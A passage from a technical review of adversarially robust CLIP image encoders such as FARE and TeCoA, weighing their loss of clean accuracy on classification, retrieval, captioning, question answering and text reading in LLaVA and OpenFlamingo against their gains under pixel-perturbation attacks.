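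Some of this loss may be specific to OpenAI's encoder. Wang and colleagues also report results for a CLIP of the same size that other developers trained on LAION-400M, a public web dataset, without robustness training. It scores 46.5% on ImageNet-A, against 70.8% for OpenAI's, although the two are close on ImageNet (72.8% and 75.5%). OpenAI's encoder is unusually good at ImageNet-A, so it has more accuracy to lose there in fine-tuning than most CLIP models would. On ObjectNet the LAION encoder scores 59.9%, still well above all four robust encoders.

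### Matching pictures with captions

Retrieval is closer than classification to what an assistant needs because it uses whole sentences. The encoder must find the right caption for each picture in a collection, or the right picture for each caption. The scores below, from Wang and colleagues, are the percentage of searches in which the correct match came first.

| Encoder | COCO: find the picture | COCO: find the caption | Flickr30k: find the picture | Flickr30k: find the caption |
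|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 36.5 | 56.4 | 65.3 | 85.1 |
| FARE² | 38.6 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| FARE⁴ | 34.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 | 77.6 |
| TeCoA² | 32.9 | 40.3 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 27.8 | 32.9 | 53.0 | 58.5 |

FARE² loses almost no retrieval performance and is slightly better than standard CLIP at finding pictures. TeCoA⁴ loses more than 23 points at finding captions on both collections. Nothing in TeCoA's training loss preserves the match between a picture and a sentence that mentions several objects and what they are doing. On COCO, every robust encoder loses more at finding captions than at finding pictures.

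*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss on Flickr30k. Its FARE encoder ranked the right caption first for 78.3% of pictures, against 86.0% for standard CLIP, and in the top ten for 97.7%, against 99.2%. The robust encoder still gets the general subject right but more often confuses captions of similar scenes.

### An audit with natural variation

Wang and colleagues measured the damage on difficult photographs as a side result. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, made such pictures the main subject. They compared 22 models, including three CLIP encoders from OpenAI, four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, and models from newer families such as Google's SigLIP2. None of the test pictures contains a computed pixel perturbation. The difficulties are of three kinds:

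- **Misleading text.** RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong label physically attached, such as a sticker or a handwritten note. The audit also used ordinary pictures with a wrong class name added by software.
- **Naturally hard photographs.** These come from ImageNet-A, where people are right about 90% of the time.
- **Odd scenes.** An image generator drew animals from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A search procedure bred the prompts over eight generations to find those whose pictures classifiers most often got wrong.

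Jia and colleagues tested each model on classifying pictures, outlining objects in them and answering questions about them. SigLIP2 had the best overall results. The robust CLIP encoders scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100. Standard CLIP did better on both, and they conclude that robust CLIP underperforms it in most of their tests. The ImageNet-A score falls within the range of 19.8% to 40.6% that Wang and colleagues measured for the four robust encoders.

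The RTA-100 result is more surprising, because one might expect an encoder that ignores fine detail to be less distracted by a written label. Jia and colleagues made heatmaps of the regions that most influenced each encoder's answer. The robust encoders' heatmaps were smoother than standard CLIP's but still shifted towards the text. Robust training may preserve a sticker's letters because they are large, while removing some of the finer evidence about the object.

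For ImageNet-A, Jia and colleagues overstate their finding when they describe it as a previously unknown risk that robust encoders "amplify natural adversarial vulnerabilities". The same loss already appears in Wang and colleagues' results from 2025, and the simplest description is that the encoder has become worse at recognising objects in hard pictures. The audit's results for outlining objects and answering questions are harder to interpret than its classification results, because those tasks need extra components on top of the encoder, and a poor fit between the two could lower the score. But the audit does show that, despite the name "robust", training against small pixel changes did not make the encoder more reliable when pictures varied in other ways, and usually made it less reliable.

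### Where in the network the changes are

Nie and colleagues investigated which layers make a fine-tuned encoder robust and which make it less accurate. They worked through standard CLIP from the input end, replacing one part after another with the corresponding part of an encoder fine-tuned by FARE or TeCoA at 4/255, and tested the hybrid after each replacement. The first part they replaced was the patch embedding, which turns each patch's pixels into a vector. The second was the attention step of the first block, in which patches exchange information.

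On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, standard CLIP had 0% accuracy under attack at 4/255. Replacing only its patch embedding with FARE's raised accuracy to 55.0%. Also using FARE's first attention step raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little. Nie and colleagues conclude that the first few layers provide most of the robustness.

**The patch embedding becomes a low-pass filter.** Any patch can be written as a sum of patterns, some varying slowly across the patch and some changing from one pixel to the next. Nie and colleagues compared the two embedding layers and found that FARE's responds more to slow patterns and less to fast ones. If a perturbation alternately adds 4 to and subtracts 4 from the pixels along a row, a layer that averages neighbouring pixels cancels it out. A shadow that darkens the whole patch by 4 comes through unchanged. The filter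 also removes real detail that alternates as quickly as the perturbation, such as a fine weave or thin lettering.

**In robust encoders, the first attention step produces almost the same output for every picture.** Nie and colleagues fed each encoder a blank white image and 500 random pictures. The average cosine similarity between the step's output for the white image and its output for a picture was 0.37 in standard CLIP and 0.95 in FARE. For pairs of unrelated photographs, the similarity was 0.37 in standard CLIP, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.985 in FARE. Later blocks still receive information about the picture, because each block adds its attention output to its input vectors. But the first step adds almost no information about the picture, and the encoder does that processing in later blocks. A comparison of all the layers supports this, since the early blocks of standard CLIP most resemble the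 third to sixth blocks of the robust encoders.

**The deeper layers fit ImageNet too closely.** The hybrids' clean accuracy on ImageNet falls while the early layers are being replaced, then levels off. On Flowers, it keeps falling as replacement reaches the deeper layers, and robust accuracy falls with it. Nie and colleagues found the same on car models and photographs of food. They say the deeper layers, which combine details into recognisable objects, overfit to ImageNet's pictures and get worse at others.

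There is reason to doubt the robust scores in these experiments. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the FARE encoder averages 56.2% on clean pictures across 16 datasets and 52.8% under attack at 4/255, a loss of only 3.4 points. Schlarmann and colleagues found a loss of 28.7 points for FARE⁴ at the same radius. Under one of the other attacks in Nie and colleagues' tests, the score stays between 54.5% and 54.6% at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, although an attack with four times the radius should do more damage. These results could arise if the attack was computed on standard CLIP and the same perturbed pictures were then shown to every encoder, because robust encoders mostly withstand such transferred attacks. If so, the 55.0% and 80.7% show only that changing the first layers makes an attack designed for the old ones less effective. An attacker with the hybrid's own weights might do far more damage.

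This doubt doesn't affect the measurements of the filter and the attention step, or the hybrids' clean accuracy, because none of them involves an attack.

### Lost detail or narrow training data?

Adversarial training could make the encoder worse on clean pictures for two reasons. The encoder might discard image detail, because any detail faint enough for an attacker to fake is unsafe to rely on. This would happen whatever pictures the developer trained on. Or the training data might be too narrow. Adversarial training changes the weights a great deal, and training on ImageNet preserves only the abilities that matter for ImageNet. Using broader pictures would reduce only this second kind of loss.

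The layer replacements suggest that lost detail and narrow training data both reduce clean accuracy. Robust early layers reduce it even on ImageNet, where the training data can't be too narrow, so lost detail is probably the cause there. Robust deeper layers reduce it on flowers and cars but not on ImageNet, as narrow training data would. A hybrid could also do badly because its standard layers receive unfamiliar input from its robust ones. That can't explain the results on Flowers, though, because the hybrids with the fewest robust layers had the best clean accuracy there.

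Nie and colleagues' results also allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from changes to the early layers. Their R-Adapt method imitates those changes in a standard CLIP with frozen weights, by blurring the input slightly and overriding most or all of the first attention step with a fixed output. This lowered clean accuracy averaged over 16 datasets from 69.8% to between 64.5% and 67.0%, depending on how they chose the fixed output, while full fine-tuning with FARE lowered it to 56.2%. On these figures, the early changes cause 3 to 5 of the 14 points lost, and changes elsewhere cause the rest. This probably understates the early loss, because the imitation is gentler than what adversarial training does to those layers.

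But finding the loss in the deeper layers doesn't prove that narrow training data caused it. Those layers might also discard detail because doing so makes the encoder more robust to attacks. Separating these explanations requires varying the training data and the attacks independently.

*Ordinary fine-tuning on narrow data.* *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) compares TeCoA and FARE versions of CLIP with one whose fine-tuning brought no real gain in robustness. All of them improved greatly on Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small pictures. The non-robust version rose from 57.6% to 77.1% and TeCoA to 70.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the non-robust version scored 84.9%, close to standard CLIP's 85.1%, while TeCoA fell to 64.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the non-robust version gained 2 points and TeCoA lost 21.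 Fitting a narrow dataset therefore did not cause these losses without adversarial training. However, CIFAR's classes are fairly similar to Tiny ImageNet's, and ordinary fine-tuning might do more harm on aircraft or satellite pictures.

Adversarial fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, which is narrower than ImageNet, makes the losses much larger. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with TeCoA, and its accuracy on car models fell from 52.1% to 34.1%. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025), a TeCoA encoder with almost the same starting score fell to 20.9%. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports nearly identical figures and gives Tiny ImageNet as the training set. On aircraft, the corresponding scores are 13.4% with ImageNet and 5.3% with Tiny ImageNet. This supports the narrow-data explanation, but training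 settings may differ between the papers, and Tiny ImageNet has smaller, less detailed images as well as fewer classes.

*Adversarial training on broader data.* Xing and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained the ViT-B/32 on a million captioned pictures taken at random from LAION-400M, slightly fewer than ImageNet has. The training task was to match each perturbed picture to its own caption among the 256 in the batch. They then tested the model on 14 datasets, with attacks at 1/255.

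| Training of the ViT-B/32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP, no fine-tuning | 62.0 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA on ImageNet | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| Caption-style matching on ImageNet class names | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Caption matching on a million web pairs | 54.3 | 34.9 |

In the third row, changing the loss while keeping ImageNet and its class names made almost no difference, so the improvement in the last row comes from the web pictures, their captions, or both. When Xing and colleagues kept ImageNet's pictures but had another model write a caption for each, robustness also improved, though less than with web pairs. Richer text therefore seems to explain part of the gain, and more varied pictures seem to explain the rest.

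Yet the web data recovered only about 3 of the roughly 11 points that TeCoA lost, and even less on the hardest datasets. Xing and colleagues compared their best web-trained encoder, which adds penalties for drifting from the original CLIP, with an ImageNet-trained encoder that has a similar penalty. On ImageNet-A, the web-trained encoder scored 13.3% and the ImageNet-trained one 12.3%, while standard CLIP scored 29.7%. On ObjectNet, they scored 22.4% and 21.5%, while standard CLIP scored 33.3%. On EuroSAT, the web-trained encoder scored 24.4%, about the same as the ImageNet-trained one, while standard CLIP scored 38.3%.

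The loss of accuracy from robustness is clearest on ImageNet when the encoder was not trained on it. The web-trained encoder scored 52.4% there, 7 points below standard CLIP, while the ImageNet-trained one scored 61.7%, 2 points above. Training on ImageNet makes up for the loss, so the good ImageNet scores of encoders like TeCoA² don't show it.

These experiments suggest that narrow data explains much of the damage to fine distinctions, such as those between car models, especially for TeCoA. They don't show that narrow data explains the losses on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet or EuroSAT, which stay almost the same with a million broader pictures. EuroSAT fits the lost-detail explanation best, since even ΔCLIP, which Wang and colleagues trained adversarially on web-scale data, gets only 37.8% there. But web collections may contain too few satellite pictures for that result to confirm the explanation.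 The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from the small ViT-B/32 at 1/255, not from LLaVA's ViT-L/14 at the larger radii.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Some researchers think accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) cites the usual source for this view, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), who constructed a simple classification task in which no model can be both robust and as accurate as possible.

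Suppose a model must decide between two classes using one strong cue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong cue points to the right class 95% of the time, and a small perturbation can't reverse it. Each weak cue is a number with mean +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak cue is almost useless, but the noise averages out over 10,000 of them, so a model that adds them all up is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak cue by 0.06 in the wrong direction, the means switch signs and the same model is right only 0.1% of the time. A model that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. This robust model has to give up almost 5 points of clean accuracy, and more training data wouldn't recover them, because the weak cues are informative but an attacker can reverse them.

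Fine texture in a photograph might work like the weak cues, and the low-pass filter in FARE's first layer suggests that the network has stopped using it. The usual reply is that most of the accuracy loss in practice comes from too little training data. People recognise a picture perturbed at 4/255 as easily as the original, so the strong cues must be enough in most photographs. On this view, learning to use only those cues takes many more examples, so more data should improve both clean and robust accuracy.

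Xing and colleagues' results give the reply some support. With 100,000 web pairs, their best method got 53.7% accuracy on clean pictures and 31.8% under attack. With a million pairs, it got 55.8% and 37.7%. If the conflict in the simple model were the only cause of the lost accuracy, more data would probably not raise both figures. Clean accuracy is still 6.2 points below standard CLIP's, and if every further tenfold increase in data added another 2.2 points, closing that gap would take about 700 million pairs. This is a crude extrapolation from two measurements, but it suggests that a million pairs might be far too few.

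More data can't help where the answer depends on detail that the attacker is allowed to change, as with the two signs that differ only in faint lettering. How much accuracy a robust encoder must lose therefore depends on the task. A perturbation of 4/255 can fake little of the detail needed to recognise a train, but it may be able to fake much of the detail needed to tell two kinds of cropland apart in a satellite image.

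## How much worse do captions and answers get?

A robust encoder harms some of an assistant's abilities more than others, because some requests need fine detail and others need hardly any. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the harm by using robust encoders as drop-in replacements for standard CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and OpenFlamingo (9 billion). The table gives scores on clean images, with the change relative to standard CLIP in brackets.

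| Assistant and encoder | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, standard CLIP | 115.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA, FARE² | 109.9 (−4.8%) | 71.1 (−8.3%) | 71.7 (−3.8%) |
| LLaVA, TeCoA² | 98.4 (−14.8%) | 57.1 (−26.3%) | 66.9 (−10.2%) |
| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 102.4 (−11.3%) | 61.6 (−20.5%) | 68.3 (−8.3%) |
| LLaVA, TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 (−23.5%) | 48.6 (−37.3%) | 63.2 (−15.2%) |
| OpenFlamingo, standard CLIP | 79.7 | 60.1 | 48.5 |
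| OpenFlamingo, FARE² | 79.1 (−0.8%) | 57.7 (−4.0%) | 47.0 (−3.1%) |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA² | 73.5 (−7.8%) | 49.5 (−17.6%) | 46.2 (−4.7%) |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE⁴ | 74.1 (−7.0%) | 51.4 (−14.5%) | 46.1 (−4.9%) |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA⁴ | 66.9 (−16.1%) | 40.9 (−31.9%) | 44.8 (−7.6%) |

In LLaVA, each of FARE²'s performance losses is less than half of FARE⁴'s. TeCoA² does worse than FARE⁴ on all three LLaVA tests, even though it was trained with half the radius. The choice of training target matters at least as much as the radius in an assistant, as it does in zero-shot classification.

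OpenFlamingo loses a smaller share of its score than LLaVA with every encoder and on every test. This may be partly because OpenFlamingo takes 224 × 224 images, the size Schlarmann and colleagues used to fine-tune their encoders, while LLaVA-1.5 was built for 336 × 336. OpenFlamingo also describes images less well to begin with, so its answers may never have used some of the detail that a robust encoder drops.

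Every robust encoder loses a larger share of its CIDEr score on Flickr30k than on COCO. The human captions probably explain more of this than LLaVA's training on many COCO pictures, since OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern without that training. Flickr30k's captions tend to describe in more detail what people are wearing and doing, and CIDEr gives extra weight to the less common words these descriptions use.

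### What goes wrong in a caption

Schlarmann and colleagues print LLaVA's captions for a number of pictures, twelve of which they picked at random. If the standard assistant's captions are roughly right, FARE⁴ gets at least four of the twelve clean pictures wrong. These are some of the differences, in shortened form:

| Standard CLIP | FARE⁴ | TeCoA⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| people in a boat on a river | people pulling a sled with a dog | people pushing a cart with a bench on it |
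| a pink hat and a phone | a pink mitten and a phone | a pink case and a phone |
| a gloved person holding a vial of liquid | a person holding a box | a person holding a blue object |
| people skiing on a snowy hill | people skiing on a snowy hill | a person walking a dog in the snow |
| two horses in the snow | a horse in the snow | a black horse in the snow |

Assistants with robust encoders usually get the setting right but mistake an object for something of similar shape and colour, or get the number wrong. They also leave out details. For example, the standard assistant describes a white and red bus, while both robust ones mention only a bus. This fits the evidence from zero-shot classification that robust encoders keep outlines and lose surface detail.

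TeCoA⁴ described the yellow train as a yellow bus when the picture was attacked. On the clean version, it correctly described a yellow train at a station, though it missed the blue that the standard assistant noticed. Attacks at 2/255 produce similar but larger errors. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA with either a TeCoA or a FARE encoder described an attacked picture of a crane as a giraffe.

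Mistakes like these affect some tests more than others. An assistant that sees one horse instead of two still answers "What animal is this?" correctly but gets "How many horses are there?" wrong. Its caption loses credit because the human captions mention both the animal and the number.

### Do other measurements agree?

Wang and colleagues, who developed ΔCLIP, tested the same TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ encoders in LLaVA a year later. Their scores for the standard assistant differ from the earlier ones by up to 6 points, but the relative losses are similar.

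| Test | Standard CLIP, 2024 | Standard CLIP, 2025 | FARE⁴ loss, 2024 | FARE⁴ loss, 2025 | TeCoA⁴ loss, 2024 | TeCoA⁴ loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 115.5 | 121.7 | 11.3% | 12.2% | 23.5% | 22.8% |
| Flickr30k | 77.5 | 78.8 | 20.5% | 20.6% | 37.3% | 35.4% |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 8.3% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 13.6% |

Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing their scores with those of Schlarmann and colleagues, because the two groups used different random samples. This concern applies only to the attacked scores, which both groups measured on 500 pictures. Both groups used all the available pictures for the clean scores, so differences between those are more likely to come from prompts, image size or software.

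The 2024 results give an estimate of how much sampling affects caption scores. LLaVA with FARE² scored 115.5 CIDEr on the COCO pictures that Schlarmann and colleagues had perturbed to fool LLaVA with standard CLIP, and 109.9 on the full set of clean pictures. A perturbation is unlikely to improve a caption, so the sample was probably easier, by 5 points or more. CIDEr can also shift with the sample because its weights depend on which phrases are rare in it. Differences between samples may be why the two groups' attacked COCO scores for FARE⁴ at 4/255 are 12 points apart (40.9 and 52.8), while their attacked VQAv2 scores are identical at 30.5.

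**Image size** changes the apparent loss more than sampling does. In a second set of tests, Wang and colleagues compared the robust encoders with the 336 × 336 version of standard CLIP. FARE⁴'s loss on VQAv2 was 8.8 points, compared with 5.1 points against the 224 × 224 version. Most of the extra 3.7 points probably come from the standard encoder's higher-resolution input. The 8.8-point figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to put the released FARE⁴ into LLaVA-1.5, but 5.1 points is a better estimate of the loss caused by robustness itself.

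The prompt probably matters most on VizWiz, where standard CLIP scores 54.1 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 38.8 in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests. The correct answer to many VizWiz questions is "unanswerable", and an assistant gives that answer more often if the prompt suggests it.

Hossain and Imteaj's results don't fit the others and deserve little weight. They report that FARE⁴ lowers LLaVA's COCO score only from 121.9 to 119.4, a loss of 2%, and that FARE² raises it to 123.5. Their attacked score for FARE⁴ at 4/255 is 83.5, twice the figure of Schlarmann and colleagues. Their table also appears to mix up benchmarks. Its scores for OpenFlamingo with standard CLIP, 23.8 on VizWiz and 48.5 on OKVQA, are exactly those that Schlarmann and colleagues report for TextVQA and VQAv2.

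*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* reports the same LLaVA scores for TeCoA and FARE as Schlarmann and colleagues, so its scores are not an independent check either.

### Which answers survive, and why?

In the tests against the 336 × 336 encoder, Wang and colleagues also used VizWiz and three other question sets. GQA has questions about objects, their properties and how they relate to each other. MME has yes-or-no questions about many kinds of content, such as whether an object is present or which landmark a picture shows. ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions from school science.

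| Test | Standard CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | Change with FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 1511.3 | 1186.5 | 1292.8 | −14.5% |
| VQAv2 | 76.6 | 62.9 | 67.8 | −11.5% |
| GQA | 62.0 | 53.6 | 56.1 | −9.5% |
| ScienceQA | 69.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | −2.9% |
| VizWiz | 54.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 | +2.4% |

Schlarmann and colleagues found similarly small losses on ScienceQA. Standard CLIP scored 64.5%, FARE² 63.4%, FARE⁴ 62.3%, TeCoA² 61.1% and TeCoA⁴ 59.9%. They conclude that FARE does not degrade an assistant's ability to solve reasoning tasks.

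We may learn little about vision from this result, however. In Schlarmann and colleagues' version of the test, the assistant also reads an explanation of the relevant concept, and it can sometimes choose the right option from the text alone. If the text and lucky guesses would bring LLaVA to 50% without any picture, the picture adds only 14.5 points. FARE⁴'s loss of 2.2 points would then be 15% of what the picture adds, which is in line with its losses on captions. The true share is unknown because they report no score without pictures.

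The MME scores also understate the loss, because random answers earn about 750 of the 2,000 possible points. Standard CLIP scores about 761 points above chance and FARE⁴ about 543, so switching to FARE⁴ loses 29% of the above-chance score, twice the loss in the table.

**Do the questions or the language model fill the gap?** OKVQA offers a partial test. Its questions need outside knowledge, which the language model has to supply, but its pictures come from COCO, like those of VQAv2. If the language model makes up for poorer vision, OKVQA should suffer less. It does in three sets of measurements:

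- Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a FARE encoder on COCO at 4/255 and swapped it into LLaVA. Accuracy fell by 11.9% on VQAv2 and 7.8% on OKVQA.
- Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, found losses of 12.0% and 8.1% with FARE⁴.
- Malik and colleagues found losses of 11.1% and 7.0% in their 2026 study with their own 336 × 336 version of FARE⁴.

This doesn't prove that the language model makes up for lost visual detail, because OKVQA questions may need less of that detail. To say which sport uses a surfboard, an assistant only has to recognise the surfboard, while VQAv2 often asks for a number or a colour.

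*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) gives some indirect support. It compares CLIP's classification with that of LLaVA models that use the same encoder and choose from a list of categories. When the list was hard for CLIP, the LLaVA models did substantially better, in one case by more than 20 points, and the choice of language model also made a difference. The paper suggests that the language model's knowledge may help to interpret ambiguous visual features. But part of the gain may come from selecting a list that is hard for CLIP.

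Schlarmann and colleagues ran the same drop-in swaps on the larger LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters), using only clean pictures, and the losses hardly changed. This counts against a strong version of the idea that the language model can make up for a worse encoder, since a bigger one should do it better.

| Test | Standard CLIP, 13B | FARE² | FARE⁴ | FARE⁴ loss, 13B | FARE⁴ loss, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
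| COCO | 119.1 | 111.9 | 101.4 | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| Flickr30k | 77.4 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 19.9% | 20.5% |
| VQAv2 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 69.1 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

On COCO, the larger model scores 3.6 points higher than the smaller one with standard CLIP, but 1.0 point lower with FARE⁴. So the text of a question can limit how far a score falls, but a larger language model doesn't make up for visual information the encoder has lost.

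**VizWiz is different** because robust encoders often raise the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured a rise from 38.8 to 42.6 with FARE and 42.5 with TeCoA, and the averages in *Robust-LLaVA* imply a similar rise for FARE⁴. In 2026, Malik and colleagues found no change (43.6 and 43.7). TeCoA and FARE score almost the same on VizWiz, although TeCoA is clearly worse on nearly everything else, so VizWiz doesn't seem to measure what these encoders lose.

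Many VizWiz photographs are blurred or badly framed, so a robust encoder has less detail to lose in them. That could explain a stable score but not a higher one, which could come from the unanswerable questions. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable. With standard CLIP, the assistant recognises 10 of these and answers 29 of the other 70 correctly, for a score of 39. With a robust encoder, it says "unanswerable" more often and gets 20 of the 30 right but only 23 of the other 70. Its score rises to 43, although it is less useful to someone who wants to know what is in the photograph. Nobody has tested this explanation, but separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether it is right.

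### How many attacks make the swap pay?

The next table compares LLaVA-1.5 7B's losses on clean images with its gains under attack. All figures are differences in points from standard CLIP, which scores 3.1 on COCO and 0.0 on VQAv2 under the 4/255 attack of Schlarmann and colleagues.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | Break-even share on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
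| FARE² | −5.6 | +27.9 | −2.8 | +23.0 | 10.9% |
| TeCoA² | −17.1 | +27.2 | −7.6 | +21.8 | 25.9% |
| FARE⁴ | −13.1 | +37.8 | −6.2 | +30.5 | 16.9% |
| TeCoA⁴ | −27.2 | +32.2 | −11.3 | +31.7 | 26.3% |

The last column is the share of attacked pictures at which the robust assistant and the standard one answer equally many questions correctly. If $L$ is the clean loss, $G$ the gain under attack and $q$ the share of attacked pictures, the swap raises average accuracy when $qG > (1-q)L$, which means when $q$ exceeds

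$$q^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

For FARE⁴ on VQAv2, this is 6.2 / (6.2 + 30.5) = 16.9%. At that rate, 169 of 1,000 questions would have an attacked image. The standard assistant correctly answers 619 (74.5%) of the other 831 and none of the attacked ones. The FARE⁴ assistant correctly answers 568 of the clean ones and 51 of the attacked ones, for the same total of 619.

FARE² breaks even earlier, when about 11% of pictures are attacked, and remains the better choice up to about 31%. Beyond that, FARE⁴'s greater robustness outweighs its lower clean accuracy. FARE⁴ breaks even at 14.4% in Wang and colleagues' results, so the estimate doesn't depend much on whose measurements we use.

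The break-even share depends more on the attacker. These figures assume the attacker has the weights of the assistant they attack. Many attackers would not know about the swap and would prepare pictures against standard CLIP. On such pictures from COCO, LLaVA scored 115.5 with FARE² and 3.1 with standard CLIP. The break-even share for captions is then about 5%, compared with 17% when the attacker has the weights of the FARE² assistant.

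Even 5% is far more than most services are likely to see, so a drop-in swap would rarely be worthwhile on average accuracy alone. But this calculation counts every wrong answer equally, and an attacker may cause errors that do much more harm than ordinary mistakes. If one wrong answer on an attacked picture does as much harm as 100 on clean ones, $G$ counts 100 times as much, and FARE²'s break-even share on VQAv2 falls to 0.12%, or about one picture in 800.

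## How much does reading text in images suffer, and why?

In both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, a robust encoder harms text reading more than any other ability that Schlarmann and colleagues tested. They measured it with TextVQA, whose images *Focus-then-Context* (2026) describes as photographs that contain text on things like signs and packaging. A question might ask for the name of a shop or the number on a bus. TextVQA scores answers by the same literal matching as VQAv2, so one wrong digit usually means no credit.

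Some evaluations add the output of a text-recognition (OCR) program to the prompt. For a photo of a shop front, that output might be "BAKER", "STREET" and "OPEN", and the assistant can answer by copying the right words even if its own encoder can't read them. In *Adversarial Training with OCR Modality Perturbation for Scene-Text Visual Question Answering* (2024), a model that takes recognised text as input reached 55.7% on TextVQA.

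Image size, as well as hints, probably helps explain why LLaVA-1.5's published scores range from 37.1 to 58.2. Wang and colleagues got 46.1 with the 336 × 336 encoder that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses and 37.0 with the 224 × 224 version, so image size may account for about 9 of the 21 points and hints for most of the rest.

Hints also make the loss from swapping encoders look smaller, because they come from an OCR program that the swap doesn't affect. Suppose the hints supply the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and each assistant answers the other 70 as accurately as it does without hints. The standard assistant would then score 56 and the FARE⁴ assistant 49, a loss of 12%, compared with 26% without hints.

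### The drop-in results

These are the clean scores that Schlarmann and colleagues measured after a drop-in swap, with the change from standard CLIP in brackets.

| Encoder | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | OpenFlamingo 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 37.1 | 39.1 | 23.8 |
| FARE² | 31.9 (−14%) | 33.8 (−14%) | 21.6 (−9%) |
| FARE⁴ | 27.6 (−26%) | 29.0 (−26%) | 18.6 (−22%) |
| TeCoA² | 24.1 (−35%) | 25.6 (−35%) | 16.6 (−30%) |
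| TeCoA⁴ | 20.7 (−44%) | 22.0 (−44%) | 15.4 (−35%) |

With each encoder, the larger LLaVA loses the same share of its text-reading performance as the smaller one, so a bigger language model doesn't help. OpenFlamingo loses a little less because it reads text so poorly to begin with.

Other measurements broadly agree. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LLaVA scored 37.0 with the 224 × 224 version of standard CLIP, 26.2 (−29%) with FARE⁴ and 19.5 (−47%) with TeCoA⁴. In the comparison with the 336 × 336 version, the corresponding scores were 46.1, 27.1 (−41%) and 20.4 (−56%). In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues got 44.1 with standard CLIP, 32.7 or 33.4 with FARE⁴, depending on the run, and 24.9 with Sim-CLIP⁴, which is trained without a frozen copy of the original encoder to keep it close to the original.

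### Why reading loses more than other questions

With FARE⁴, LLaVA loses 26% of its score on TextVQA but only 8% on VQAv2. Part of the reason must be that the language model can't infer the name on a sign from the rest of the picture. A blurry shape under someone's arm on a beach is probably a surfboard, but nothing in the scene suggests a phone number.

Small reading errors also add up within a word. Suppose an assistant reads each character correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets a seven-character answer right 87% of the time. If a robust encoder lowers the figure for each character to 94%, the answer is right only 65% of the time. That is a fall of a quarter, about what FARE⁴ causes, from a loss of 4 points per character. (The language model can repair a familiar word with one bad letter, so the effect should be strongest for numbers and unusual names.)

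However, the comparison with VQAv2 exaggerates the difference, because many VQAv2 questions have answers that are easy to guess, such as "yes" or "2". When Malik and colleagues ran a fairly weak attack on LLaVA with standard CLIP, it scored about 34 on VQAv2 at radii of both 2/255 and 8/255. This suggests that the assistant gets roughly 34 points without useful information from the picture. On TextVQA, the same attack at 8/255 reduced the score to 7.

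If we subtract these amounts, FARE⁴'s loss in the same experiments rises from 12% to 21% on VQAv2 and from 26% to 31% on TextVQA. The estimate is rough, since an attacked picture isn't the same as no picture, but it suggests that robust encoders harm reading perhaps one and a half times as much as other visual abilities, rather than three times as much.

### Reading under attack

The next table shows LLaVA's TextVQA scores under the attacks of Schlarmann and colleagues. The last column shows what share of pictures would have to be attacked for the swap to break even, calculated as for VQAv2 but with the TextVQA scores at 4/255.

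| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | – |
| FARE² | 31.9 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 36% |
| FARE⁴ | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 | 47% |
| TeCoA² | 24.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 60% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 20.7 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 64% |

Under attack at 4/255, FARE⁴'s reading score is 10.9 points, about 40% of its clean score. It keeps the same share of its COCO caption score and 45% of its VQAv2 score, so an attack doesn't damage reading much more than other abilities, and the attacked reading score is low mainly because the clean score is already low.

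For an assistant that mostly reads text, switching to a robust encoder would raise average accuracy only if attackers had altered more than a third of its images. The break-even share on VQAv2 was much lower, at 11% for FARE² and 17% for FARE⁴. OpenFlamingo gains almost nothing from the switch, since its best score at 4/255 is 2.9.

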